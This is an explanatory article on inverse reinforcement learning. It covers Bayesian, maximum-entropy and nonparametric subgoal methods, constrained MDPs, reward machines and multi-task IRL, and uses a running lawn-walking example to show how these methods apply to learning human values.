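# Inferring goals and constraints from demonstrations, and what this offers for learning human values

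## What it means to infer goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number that scores how well things are going, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In IRL, the behaviour is given and the reward has to be inferred. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts from his formulation: given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and of its sensory inputs, and a model of its surroundings, determine the reward function it is optimising.

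The person or agent being observed is called the demonstrator, though many demonstrators don't know they are demonstrating anything. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists typical examples: workers choosing between job offers, doctors whose treatment decisions reflect an implicit view of risk and benefit, and pilots flying helicopters. Economists have studied much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

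### Describing a task

Nearly all of this work describes a task, such as driving to work, as a Markov decision process (MDP). A state is the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and the traffic around it. An action is something the driver can do in that state, such as turning left. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. For example, turning onto the bridge usually gets the car across the river but occasionally leaves it stuck in traffic. ("Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.) The reward function R(s,a) scores each step, perhaps with minus one for every minute on the road and a large bonus for arriving. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29 now.

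A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "take the bridge unless there is a queue". To compare actions one needs the action value Q*(s,a), which is the total discounted reward the driver can expect after taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible from there on:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′)

Here T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The Q* of turning onto the bridge therefore accounts for the jam that may lie beyond it and the best way out of that jam. An optimal driver always takes an action with the highest Q*.

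The driver chooses actions according to Q*, which makes the inverse problem harder. A driver who heads away from the office for two streets to reach the motorway doesn't necessarily like those two streets. The driver's choices already take account of everything the driver expects to follow, and the observer has to work back from them to the rewards of single steps.

### Why look for a reward at all

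A more direct way than inferring goals to have a machine do what the demonstrator did is to copy the demonstrator's policy. Behaviour cloning does this by treating the demonstrations as labelled examples, with the state as input and the action as the right answer. It does not need to assume that the demonstrator was pursuing a goal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point to two weaknesses. Small prediction errors take the copy into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples and makes further errors. A copied policy also transfers badly to an environment that works differently. Someone who has only memorised a driver's turns is stuck if one of the roads closes, but could plan a new route if they knew where the driver was going and what the driver wanted to avoid on the way.

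Ramachandran and Amir's main argument for IRL is that the reward function is generally the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task, because one can compute a new policy from it whenever the environment changes. Rawat and Rust give an economic example. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that no record exists of how Danes behave when cars are cheap. A summary of past behaviour is therefore little help in predicting the effects of a tax cut. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what car owners want from their choices under the high tax, then calculated what people with those wants would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

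The argument holds only if the observer has found the right reward. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called the key difficulty degeneracy, meaning that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, including the reward that is zero everywhere. To choose among these, they preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. This is a sensible heuristic, but nothing guarantees that the demonstrator's real reward has that property.

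### A demonstrator who usually chooses well

Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour. Real people take wrong turnings, and an observer who insists on optimality has to throw out the true reward after a single slip. The usual remedy is to assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks better actions exponentially more often:

P(a|s,R) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s,a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s, so that the probabilities add to one. The coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator comes closer to never making a mistake. Only differences in Q* matter. If one action is better than another by one unit, the odds in its favour are exp(β) to one, which is about 2.7 to one at β = 1 and about 20 to one at β = 3. The model therefore assumes that people make large mistakes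 much less often than small ones. It remains in general use, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard model.

Ramachandran and Amir put this formula to work in a Bayesian method. They make two assumptions about the demonstrator, namely that he is trying to maximise his total reward (he isn't trying things out to see what happens) and that his policy stays the same over time. Given those, the choices are independent once the reward is fixed, and the probability of a whole record D of states and actions is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the observer's belief about the reward after seeing the record:

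P(R|D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁|s₁,R) × P(a₂|s₂,R) × … × P(aₖ|sₖ,R)

P(R) is the prior, what the observer believed beforehand. It can be flat, or it can reflect knowledge about the kind of task. For tasks where most states probably matter very little, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that concentrates near zero. For a planning task with a few goals, they suggest one that favours rewards at the high and low ends of the range.

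A Bayesian method infers a probability distribution over reward functions, which suits this problem because the evidence rarely points to just one. Suppose an agent keeps taking an action that leads to three different states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The agent may value any one of the three. A method that returns a single reward function has to choose between these explanations, while the posterior retains all three until there is more evidence.

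A machine that has to act on this belief needs a single policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. This is because the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, so averaging the rewards first gives the same result as averaging the values afterwards. They tested the method on randomly generated tasks with between 10 and 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator, one that had not finished learning the task and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. It recovered both the reward and a good policy more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. However, the demonstrators were simulated agents whose shortcomings the experimenters had chosen.

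Models differ on where the randomness in behaviour comes from. In the economists' model, the demonstrator makes no mistakes, but on each occasion every option has some extra attraction or drawback that the demonstrator can see and the observer can't. In the machine-learning model, the demonstrator gets a bonus for keeping behaviour varied. Kang proves that the two models predict the same behaviour when their scales are matched, so an observer can't tell them apart, however much data they have. This is a little uncomfortable for anyone who wants to know what a person values, because an odd choice is noise in one model and had a good reason in the other.

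### Scoring whole routes

The formula above scores one action at a time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. When actions have certain outcomes, their model is

P(τ|R) ∝ exp(β R(τ))

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory τ. They write that total as a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and absorb β into the weights. The form comes from a principle of caution. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the average features of the demonstrated ones, and among these the observer chooses the one with the greatest entropy, the one that commits itself least on everything else. Fitting the weights means adjusting them until the routes the model predicts have, on average, the same features as the routes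 people took.

The two models can give different probabilities even on a very simple road map. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction the driver can take the third route or a road that later forks into the first and second. A model that scores actions by Q* gives each option at the junction 50%, because both are equally good. The fork then splits one of those halves, so the routes get 25%, 25% and 50%. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a defect, because the best plan may then not be the most probable one. Later versions still score individual actions, but they replace the maximum over next actions in Q* with a smoothed maximum that rises when several good options are open. On this map, the smoothed value makes the driver twice as likely to take the forking road as the third route, which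 restores the equal thirds.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to satellite tracking data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The action-by-action model reached 77.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. Most of the gain over the fastest-route prediction came from learning drivers' preferences, and the choice between the two models mattered much less.

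### Goals, costs and hard constraints

So far, a single reward function has covered everything a demonstrator cares about, which hides the everyday distinction between goals, costs and hard constraints. Someone driving to the airport has the goal of catching the plane. The toll on the fast road is a cost, which the driver would rather avoid but will pay if the time saved is worth it. The driver may also have hard constraints, which are things they will not do whatever the reward, such as mounting the pavement to get past a queue. A cost enters the reward function as a negative number, whereas a hard constraint removes options altogether. The hard constraints form a set C of forbidden state-action pairs, and the demonstrator gets as much reward as possible without using any pair in C.

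The standard framework for rules of this sort is the constrained MDP, which *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds to the MDP one or more cost functions c(s,a), none of them negative, each with a budget d. The agent maximises expected reward subject to

E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ d

so that the expected discounted cost stays within the budget. With a budget of zero the agent can never take an action that carries any cost, and the constraint is hard: C is then the set of all pairs with a cost above zero. With a positive budget the constraint is soft, and as Liu and colleagues note, the agent may even run into something very costly provided the chance of it is small enough. A budget is also different from a price. A family that allows itself two takeaway meals a month has a budget, and one that finds takeaways expensive, but orders as many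 as seem worth the money, is responding to a price.

Researchers disagree about whether to look for hard or soft constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses hard constraints because safety rules and physical laws are often hard. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) objects that where outcomes are partly random, nobody can reduce the probability of a violation to zero. No driver can guarantee never to hit anything, so a rule that demanded this would rule out driving. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) also works with soft constraints and considers how people trade them off. Both sides seem right about some rules, but a demonstration doesn't directly show an observer which kind of rule was in force.

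### The walk round the lawn

A small example shows the difficulty. A person walks from a gate to a front door, with a lawn in between. Going straight across takes 4 units of time and effort, and walking round takes 6. The person walks round five days in a row.

If only those two numbers mattered, crossing would always be the better choice. Something the observer has left out explains the five detours more naturally than chance does. The person may regard crossing the grass as banned, which would put it in C. They may dislike walking on grass, which is a cost, and would cross if they were in enough of a hurry. They may be following a habit that they formed when the lawn was newly sown and never reconsidered. Or they may wrongly believe that the lawn is muddy.

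Each reading changes a different part of the model. The ban changes the set of permitted actions, and the dislike changes the reward. The habit breaks the link between reward and action, because the person has stopped choosing what is best. The belief about mud changes the person's own estimate of the transition probabilities. Standard IRL cannot represent the last two. Ramachandran and Amir assume a demonstrator who is trying to maximise reward, which rules out the habit. Rawat and Rust describe the common assumption of rational expectations, under which people's beliefs about what their actions will lead to match the real probabilities, which rules out a mistaken belief about the mud. An algorithm built on these assumptions will still produce an answer, most likely that the person dislikes grass.

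Which of the four readings is right hardly matters for predicting tomorrow's walk, since all of them imply another detour. It matters a good deal for value learning, in which an AI system learns what people value instead of being given a fixed objective. The system starts out uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models inferring goals from behaviour as a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function, which the robot doesn't know at the start, scores both players. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an obvious tool for the robot. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), IRL in its most general form could learn human preferences from raw observations of behaviour, but only with assumptions about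 how reward and behaviour are related.

Now suppose the person asks a robot to fetch a parcel quickly from the gate. If crossing the lawn is banned, the robot should go round however urgent the errand is. If the person merely dislikes the feel of grass, they may not mind a robot crossing it. If the detour was a habit, the robot can cross the lawn and perhaps mention the shorter route. And if the person wrongly believed the lawn was muddy, the most useful thing the robot can do is tell them it is dry, which it would have no reason to do if it had attributed the detours to a dislike of grass.

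## Splitting a demonstration into subgoals

A fifth possible explanation for the walk round the lawn is that the person had two errands, going first to a letterbox at the corner of the garden and then to the front door. The first half of the walk is a wasteful way to reach the door but a sensible way to reach the letterbox.

A single reward function can explain some pairs of errands, for instance with a small reward at the letterbox and a larger one at the door. It fails when the person crosses the same ground in a different direction for each errand. Someone who comes out of the door, empties the letterbox and goes back in steps on every paving stone twice, once in each direction. If the reward depends only on where the person stands, then on each stone either one direction is better, or both are equally good and the reward doesn't explain either choice. The observer could add "has the post"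 to the state, but would have to know beforehand that the post mattered.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) instead divides a demonstration into groups of steps and gives each group its own very simple reward function. The observer doesn't have to specify the number of groups because the method is nonparametric, meaning that its number of parameters can grow with the data.

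### One rewarding state per group

Each group has a subgoal g, which is a single state, and a reward function that is zero everywhere else:

R_g(s) = c if s = g, and 0 otherwise

where c is a positive constant. (A subgoal can also be a set of states that share a feature value, such as every square next to a wall.) While heading for g, the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational as before, except that the action values, written Q*(s,a;g), are those for the reward R_g. The resulting probability of action a in state s is P(a|s,g).

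Such simple rewards leave few candidates to search. On a grid of 400 squares, a group has at most 400 possible subgoals, whereas a general reward function assigns a separate number to each square.

### The Chinese restaurant process

The observer also needs a prior over ways of grouping the steps, and Michini and How use the Chinese restaurant process. Imagine a restaurant with an unlimited supply of tables. Customers arrive one at a time, and the first takes the first table. Customer i then chooses as follows:

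P(join a table where n people sit) = n / (i − 1 + η)

P(start a new table) = η / (i − 1 + η)

The customers are the observed steps, the tables are the groups, and each table has one subgoal.

With η = 1, the second customer joins the first with probability 1/2. Suppose they do. The third then joins the pair with probability 2/3 or starts a new table with probability 1/3. Suppose they start a new table. The fourth joins the pair with probability 2/4, joins the single customer with probability 1/4, or sits alone with probability 1/4. If the fourth joins the pair, the whole seating has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. If the third had joined the pair and the fourth had sat alone, the probability would have been 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/12. The probability of a seating depends only on the sizes of the groups and not on the order of arrival, a property called exchangeability. This property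 makes the computation easy, but it also causes the method's main weakness.

Customers are more likely to join tables that already have more people, so the process favours a few large groups over many small ones. The concentration η controls how readily new groups form. With η = 1, the expected number of groups is about five for 100 steps and seven or eight for 1,000.

### Putting the pieces together

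Write zᵢ for the group that step i belongs to, and gⱼ for the subgoal of group j. The joint distribution of the actions, the grouping and the subgoals, given the states, is

P(a,z,g|s) = P(z) × Πⱼ P(gⱼ) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ|sᵢ,g(zᵢ))

where Π stands for a product and g(zᵢ) is the subgoal of step i's group. P(z) is the probability of the seating, found by multiplying the restaurant probabilities in order of arrival as in the example. (Michini and How print each of these factors as conditional on all the other customers, which is right for the sampling step below but not here.) P(gⱼ) is the prior on subgoals. The last product says how well the subgoals account for the actions.

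The observer sees the states and actions and wants the posterior over groupings and subgoals. Computing it exactly would mean comparing every possible grouping, and even ten steps can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Michini and How therefore use Gibbs sampling, which starts from a guess at all the unknowns and redraws them one at a time, each from its distribution given the current values of the others. After many rounds of redrawing, the share of samples containing a given combination approximates that combination's posterior probability.

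One kind of update moves a single step between groups:

P(zᵢ = j | the rest) ∝ nⱼ × P(aᵢ|sᵢ,gⱼ) for an existing group

P(zᵢ = new | the rest) ∝ η × P(aᵢ|sᵢ,g_new) for a new group

where nⱼ is the number of other steps in group j and g_new is a fresh subgoal drawn from the prior. Exchangeability allows the algorithm to treat any step as if it were the last customer to arrive. Suppose six other steps head for the letterbox and three for the door, with η = 1. The step in question has probability 0.05 if the person was heading for the letterbox, 0.6 if they were heading for the door and 0.3 under the freshly drawn subgoal. The weights are 6 × 0.05 = 0.3, 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The step therefore goes to the door group with probability 75%, even though the letterbox group is twice as large.

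The other kind of update redraws the subgoal of a group, given the steps now in it:

P(gⱼ = g | the rest) ∝ P(g) × Π P(aᵢ|sᵢ,g), over the steps i in group j

Michini and How's paper prints a sum over the steps where this formula has a product. The product is correct because the choices are independent once the subgoal is fixed, so their probabilities multiply, as in the joint distribution. The sum and the product can favour different subgoals. Suppose a group has two steps, and one candidate subgoal gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while another gives them 0.95 and 0.1. The sums are 1 and 1.05, which favours the second candidate even though it makes one of the steps unlikely. The products are 0.25 and 0.095, which favours the first.

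The algorithm returns the grouping and subgoals with the highest posterior probability among its samples. Michini and How prove that, as the number of iterations approaches infinity, this answer has the best possible chance of being exactly right. The proof assumes that the demonstrator behaves as the model describes, and it gives no rate of convergence. An observer can learn from the subgoals where the demonstrator was heading, but not whether they cared about the place itself or only needed to pass through it.

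### Why only visited states can be subgoals

Each candidate subgoal needs its own Q*, and finding Q* means solving a planning problem. To limit the work, Michini and How consider only states the demonstrator visited as candidates. This assumes the demonstrator reached every subgoal, though not necessarily by the best route. A demonstration that covers 60 different squares then needs at most 60 value functions. The algorithm computes them all before sampling and afterwards only looks them up. Most other IRL methods search through a continuous range of rewards and have to solve a new planning problem whenever they change their reward estimate.

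The method can mistake a constraint for a subgoal. If there is no letterbox, and the person walks around the lawn only because walking on the grass is banned, the first steps along the edge look like mistakes by someone heading for the door. A subgoal at the corner would explain those steps, so the method will tend to put one there. It can't represent the ban unless the model includes constraints.

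### Tests on a grid

Michini and How tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with walls. The simulated demonstrator could move in eight directions or stay put, and each move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. In the first test, the demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn. The method found all three, and the number of observed choices that the learned policy got wrong (its loss) reached its minimum after about 40 iterations. Some steps still had no settled group after 100 iterations, because they were on the way to more than one subgoal.

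In the second test, the demonstrator followed a single reward function built from the distances to six landmarks. This suited three older methods: Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, maximum margin planning, and Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL. The subgoal method did as well as these three, although its assumptions no longer held.

In the third test, the demonstrator followed a loop from the bottom of the grid through three subgoals and back to the start. The subgoal method recovered all four subgoals, counting the start, but none of the older methods converged. If moves never slip, an agent that can stand still and whose reward depends only on its square never does better by circling than by stopping at the best square on the loop.

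Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, a doctoral thesis, gives run times for the second test, in seconds:

| Method | Total | Iterations needed | Start-up | Each iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 16.9 | 10 | 0.42 | 1.65 |
| Subgoal method | 17.4 | 10 | 15.3 | 0.21 |
| Maximum margin planning | 23.6 | 20 | 0.41 | 1.16 |
| Bayesian IRL | 344 | 105 | 0.56 | 3.27 |

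The subgoal method's iterations are very quick because it does nearly all its computation before they begin. Its total running time was slightly longer than feature matching's, on an example Michini chose so that the two would take about the same time. The subgoal method should be faster when demonstrations are short and have many subgoals, but slower when they are long and have only one goal, since it solves a planning problem for every state visited.

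The thesis also extends the method beyond small grids. A drone moving in two dimensions within a square metre would need more than ten billion states, even at a modest resolution, which is too many to compute Q* in practice. Michini instead compares the demonstrator's action with the one a simple controller would take to steer towards the candidate subgoal. The closer the two actions, the more probable the subgoal. In one experiment, a person moved a switched-off drone by hand. The algorithm reduced the movement to four subgoals, and a working drone flew the route using them as waypoints.

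### Trouble in new situations

The grid tests measured how well each method reproduced choices it was trained on. A helpful robot must also predict what the person would want on squares they never crossed. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) argue that the subgoal method has no reasonable way to do this, which they attribute to exchangeability.

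Suppose 60 of 100 observed steps were towards the letterbox and 40 towards the door. For any new square, the restaurant process then gives the letterbox a probability of about 60%, even if the square is right in front of the door, because it uses the sizes of the groups but not the locations of their members. Michini and How's suggestion, to choose the subgoal for a new state by summing over the actions the demonstrator might take there, has the same problem. The action probabilities under any subgoal add up to one, so the sum depends only on the group sizes, and the largest group is chosen for every new state.

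The method ignores time in the same way. Shuffling the record of the walk would not change the posterior. People usually stick with a subgoal for a while, so one sideways step in the middle of a straight walk is probably a slip, but a model that ignores the order of steps may treat it as a change of subgoal. Michini and How also suggested following the subgoals in the order in which the demonstrator reached them. This helps with a single recorded trajectory, but not with several trajectories that don't line up or with observations without timestamps.

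Šošić and colleagues also object to the softmax, the exponential formula for P(a|s,g). Doubling the arbitrary reward c has the same effect as doubling β, so the demonstrator seems more competent just because the observer chose a larger reward. The predicted choices also become more random with distance from the subgoal. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor with γ = 0.9, c = 1 and no slips, and collects the reward on every turn it spends at the subgoal. A step towards the subgoal is worth 0.66 more than a step back from ten squares away, but only 0.08 more from thirty squares away. At β = 3, the odds of stepping forward rather than back are about seven to one at ten squares and 1.3 to one at thirty. Under the softmax, someone who walks steadily towards a distant door therefore looks more like a person heading for something nearby.

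Subgoals on borders and in corners get too much probability for a related reason. When moves sometimes go in the wrong direction, an agent at the edge of the grid often hits the wall and stays where it is. It therefore collects a reward at an edge square more often than it would in the open, which raises the Q* values and makes the observed steps seem more deliberate. For a short walk straight up the grid, Šošić and colleagues found that the original model gave high probability to subgoals along the top border and in the corners, even though the walk gave no evidence for the corners.

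### Grouping by distance in space or time

Their remedy for the softmax is to rescale the action values in each state before applying the exponential:

Q°(s,a;g) = (Q*(s,a;g) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest values are over the actions available in s. The best action now scores 1 and the worst scores 0. At β = 3 the best is about 20 times as probable as the worst, however far away the subgoal is and whatever the value of c. This has a cost which Šošić and colleagues don't dwell on. The ordinary Boltzmann model assumes that people take more care when more is at stake, and the rescaling removes that. A person choosing between two almost equally good turnings becomes as reliable as one deciding whether to step off a cliff.

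To repair the grouping, Šošić and colleagues use a distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process. Each customer picks another customer to sit with, usually someone close by, or themselves, instead of picking a table. The probability of linking i to j is proportional to f(distance from i to j), where f decreases with distance, and the probability of a self-link is proportional to a constant. Everyone connected by a chain of links belongs to the same group. If f halves with every second, for example, a link to a step one second away has weight 0.5 and a link to a step ten seconds away has weight about 0.001. A stray step in the middle of a walk is then likely to stay in the same group as its neighbours.

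There are two versions. The temporal version links observed steps according to the time between them, and it suits a demonstrator whose intentions change. The spatial version links states, including unvisited ones, which can therefore take their subgoals from their neighbours. It suits a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same place. The distance from one state to another is the expected number of steps to get there when moving as efficiently as possible, so this version also works for tasks that have no map. Adding a small constant to f allows distant regions to share a subgoal, which is useful when the demonstrator approaches the same place from several sides.

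The spatial version did well on randomly generated tasks with 100 states, where the simulated demonstrator made the best choice 90% of the time. When only a few states carried rewards, both it and the original method beat maximum margin and maximum entropy IRL on small amounts of data. With rewards in many states, the original method did much worse, but the spatial version still outperformed the other methods. Šošić and colleagues also tried finding subgoals with the original method and then assigning nearby states to them, but this worked less well than using distance while finding the subgoals.

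They tested the temporal version on eight movements that a person had demonstrated by guiding a robot arm. They marked the true subgoals by hand and measured how far each method's subgoals were from them. The temporal version's error was more than 70% lower on average than the original method's, and for most movements it was about the width of one grid square (1 cm). Marking subgoals by hand is somewhat subjective near the transitions between them, but that can't explain a 70% reduction. The temporal version uses both a new likelihood and a new grouping, however, and the tests don't show how much each change contributed.

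### Rewards that remember

Even the temporal version doesn't represent why one subgoal follows another. It can find that the person went to the letterbox and then to the door, but it has no rule that they should go in only once they have the post. A reward machine can express such a rule. It is a finite-state machine whose state changes when the agent encounters certain labelled things, and the reward for reaching a place depends on the current state. In a coffee-delivery task, for instance, the agent is rewarded for reaching the office only if it has already picked up a coffee.

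Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer reward machines from behaviour alone. Combining the machine's state with the agent's position produces a larger but ordinary MDP, so the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of the demonstration under any candidate machine. The algorithm searches for the machine with the highest posterior probability by randomly changing a candidate. At first it accepts changes that lower this probability fairly freely, but towards the end it rarely does.

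They tried this on three small grids. In one, the reward was 2 for strong coffee and 1 for weak coffee. The demonstrator, who made random mistakes, averaged 1.37 per episode. An agent trained on the inferred reward averaged 2, so it had learned what the demonstrator was trying to do and did it better. But the observer had to specify a lot in advance, including the labels, the possible sizes of reward and the number of states in the machine. Michini and How chose the Chinese restaurant process to avoid fixing a similar number, the number of subgoals, in advance.

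### Grouping people instead of steps

Demonstrations also differ because different people give them. If half of a family's visitors walk around the lawn and half walk across it, the most likely explanation is that there are two kinds of visitor, not that each visitor has two subgoals. The learner should then group whole trajectories and infer a full reward function for each group.

Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, describe the two main approaches. The first, which Babeş-Vroman and colleagues published in 2011, requires the observer to specify the number of groups. It uses the current reward functions to calculate the probability that each trajectory came from each group. It then refits each group's reward, giving more weight to the trajectories that probably belong there, and repeats both steps. For example, if two groups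 are equally common and a trajectory is four times as probable under the first group's reward as under the second's, 80% of its weight goes to the first group. In 2012, Choi and Kim removed the need to specify the number of groups by combining Bayesian IRL with a nonparametric prior. Rajasekaran and colleagues combine the two approaches and save time by not fully solving each group's IRL problem in every round.

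They also warn that separate groups may be a sign that the model is missing something. The visitors who cross the lawn might want the same things as those who go round it, but have come on dry days rather than wet ones. Adding the weather to the state would then let one reward function explain both groups.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give each demonstration its own reward function, which is a less crude way to describe how people differ than sorting them into types. They assume that these functions come from a shared distribution, which the observer learns at the same time. The estimate for someone seen only once therefore draws on what other people tend to want. In simulations with one short demonstration per task, the advantage of this pooling grew as demonstrations accumulated, while a model with one common reward slowly got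 worse.

Like Šošić and colleagues, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf object to the softmax, which they call "awkward and hard to justify". In a second version of their model, the observer instead states a belief about how far the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. This belief is easier to think about than β, but the observer still needs some basis for it.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) extends the pooling idea to many people at once. It assumes that each person's tendencies to choose one action over another are a mixture of a few shared patterns, in proportions that differ from person to person. In one example, a city plans to close a train line and wants to predict how commuters will re-route. Each commuter uses only a small part of the network, so their own journeys are little help in predicting what they would do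 elsewhere. Under the mixture assumption, other commuters' journeys can fill the gaps, provided that the people observed in each place differ enough for the patterns to be distinguished.

The assumption also saves computing time, because the slow step runs once for each pattern instead of once for each person. With 128 simulated agents, the method was between 4 and 13 times as fast as a comparable method that treated each agent separately. Tran and colleagues also compared it with a method that sorts agents into four groups, measuring how well the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones in states the agent had not visited. The two methods tied at 0.88 on a driving task, but the mixture method scored 0.53 against 0.24 on a navigation task and 0.78 against 0.35 on a simulated recommendation service. The preferences of these artificial agents varied along just four hidden dimensions,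 which is close to what the method assumes. Tran and colleagues have not yet tested it on the behaviour of real people, whose preferences may not reduce to a few shared patterns.

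## Inferring subgoals and local constraints from one demonstration

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a clamp to the end of a pipe and then pass it along the pipe. On the way there, the clamp can take almost any route and point in any direction. Once it reaches the pipe, it has to stay centred and lined up, or the two will collide. A few subgoals describe the first part well. Subgoals could also describe the second part for one particular pipe, but a pipe with different bends would need different ones. A rule to keep the clamp lined up with the pipe works for every bend, as long as it applies only once the clamp has arrived.

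Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rules of this kind, which they call locally active constraints because each holds for only part of a task. Other methods, including those in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) and *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), infer constraints that hold throughout a task. Park and colleagues' method, constraint-based Bayesian nonparametric IRL (CBN-IRL), extends Michini and How's subgoal method. It learns a separate subgoal and set of constraints for each segment of the task from a single demonstration.

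### What a segment allows

The observer starts with a list of features, which are measurements such as the distance to the nearest wall. Within a segment, each feature i gives one simple constraint:

|fᵢ(s) − f̂ᵢ| ≤ ζ

Here fᵢ(s) is the feature's value in state s, f̂ᵢ is its average over the demonstrated steps in that segment, and ζ is a tolerance. Suppose the person walking round the lawn is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres from the edge of the grass on three successive steps. The average is 1 metre, so with a tolerance of 0.3 metres the constraint allows distances between 0.7 and 1.3 metres.

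The constraint keeps the person off the grass, but it also forbids walking two metres away from it, which would be harmless, because it only allows a band around what the demonstrator did. Many real rules set only a minimum or a maximum, such as a minimum distance from a hot stove, and the band is stricter than those rules.

A segment's constraint then changes the transition probabilities:

T_C(s′|s,a) = 0 if s′ breaks the constraint, and T(s′|s,a) / Σ T(s″|s,a) otherwise

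where the sum is over the states s″ that satisfy the constraint. Suppose a step along the edge of the lawn goes straight ahead with probability 0.8, veers onto the grass with probability 0.1 and veers away from it with probability 0.1. If the constraint rules out the grass, the remaining probabilities become 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. An action that could only end on the grass has no outcomes left, so it belongs to the set of forbidden state-action pairs. This set is Cⱼ for segment j, a local version of C.

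The rescaling makes the constraint work more like a fence than a rule. In the formula, the walker can't end up on the grass by accident, so they have no reason to leave a margin. If a rule merely forbade the grass, a careful walker who sometimes veers would keep well away from it. This makes little difference when movements are precise, but it would matter for a demonstrator who was visibly leaving room for error.

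### Finding the segments and their rules together

The action values now depend on both the subgoal and the constraint, as Q*(s,a;gⱼ,Cⱼ), and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with respect to them. The grouping prior is still the Chinese restaurant process. Park and colleagues use blocked Gibbs sampling, which redraws some of the unknowns together instead of one at a time. The sampler alternates between two updates. One assigns each step to a segment:

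P(zᵢ = j | the rest) ∝ nⱼ × P(aᵢ|sᵢ,gⱼ,Cⱼ)

with η in place of nⱼ for a new segment. The other redraws a segment's subgoal and constraint as a pair:

P(gⱼ,Cⱼ | the rest) ∝ P(gⱼ,Cⱼ) × Π P(aᵢ|sᵢ,gⱼ,Cⱼ), over the steps i in segment j

(The paper has a sum where this formula has a product, the same error as in Michini and How's paper.) It makes sense to sample the subgoal and constraint together because the door is a plausible subgoal for the walk round the lawn only if the grass is also off limits.

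Adding constraints tends to reduce the number of segments. Suppose the walk round the lawn takes ten steps, five along each side. The observer can explain it with two segments, one ending at the corner and one at the door, or with a single segment ending at the door and a constraint against walking on the grass. With η = 1, the restaurant process gives the single group a probability of 1/10 and the split into two groups of five a probability of 1/6,300. If both explanations fit the actions equally well, this favours the single segment by 630 to one, before applying any prior on the constraints.

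The preference is the same whether or not there is a letterbox at the corner, so a real trip to the letterbox can be mistaken for a ban on crossing the grass. Michini and How's method tends to make the opposite mistake.

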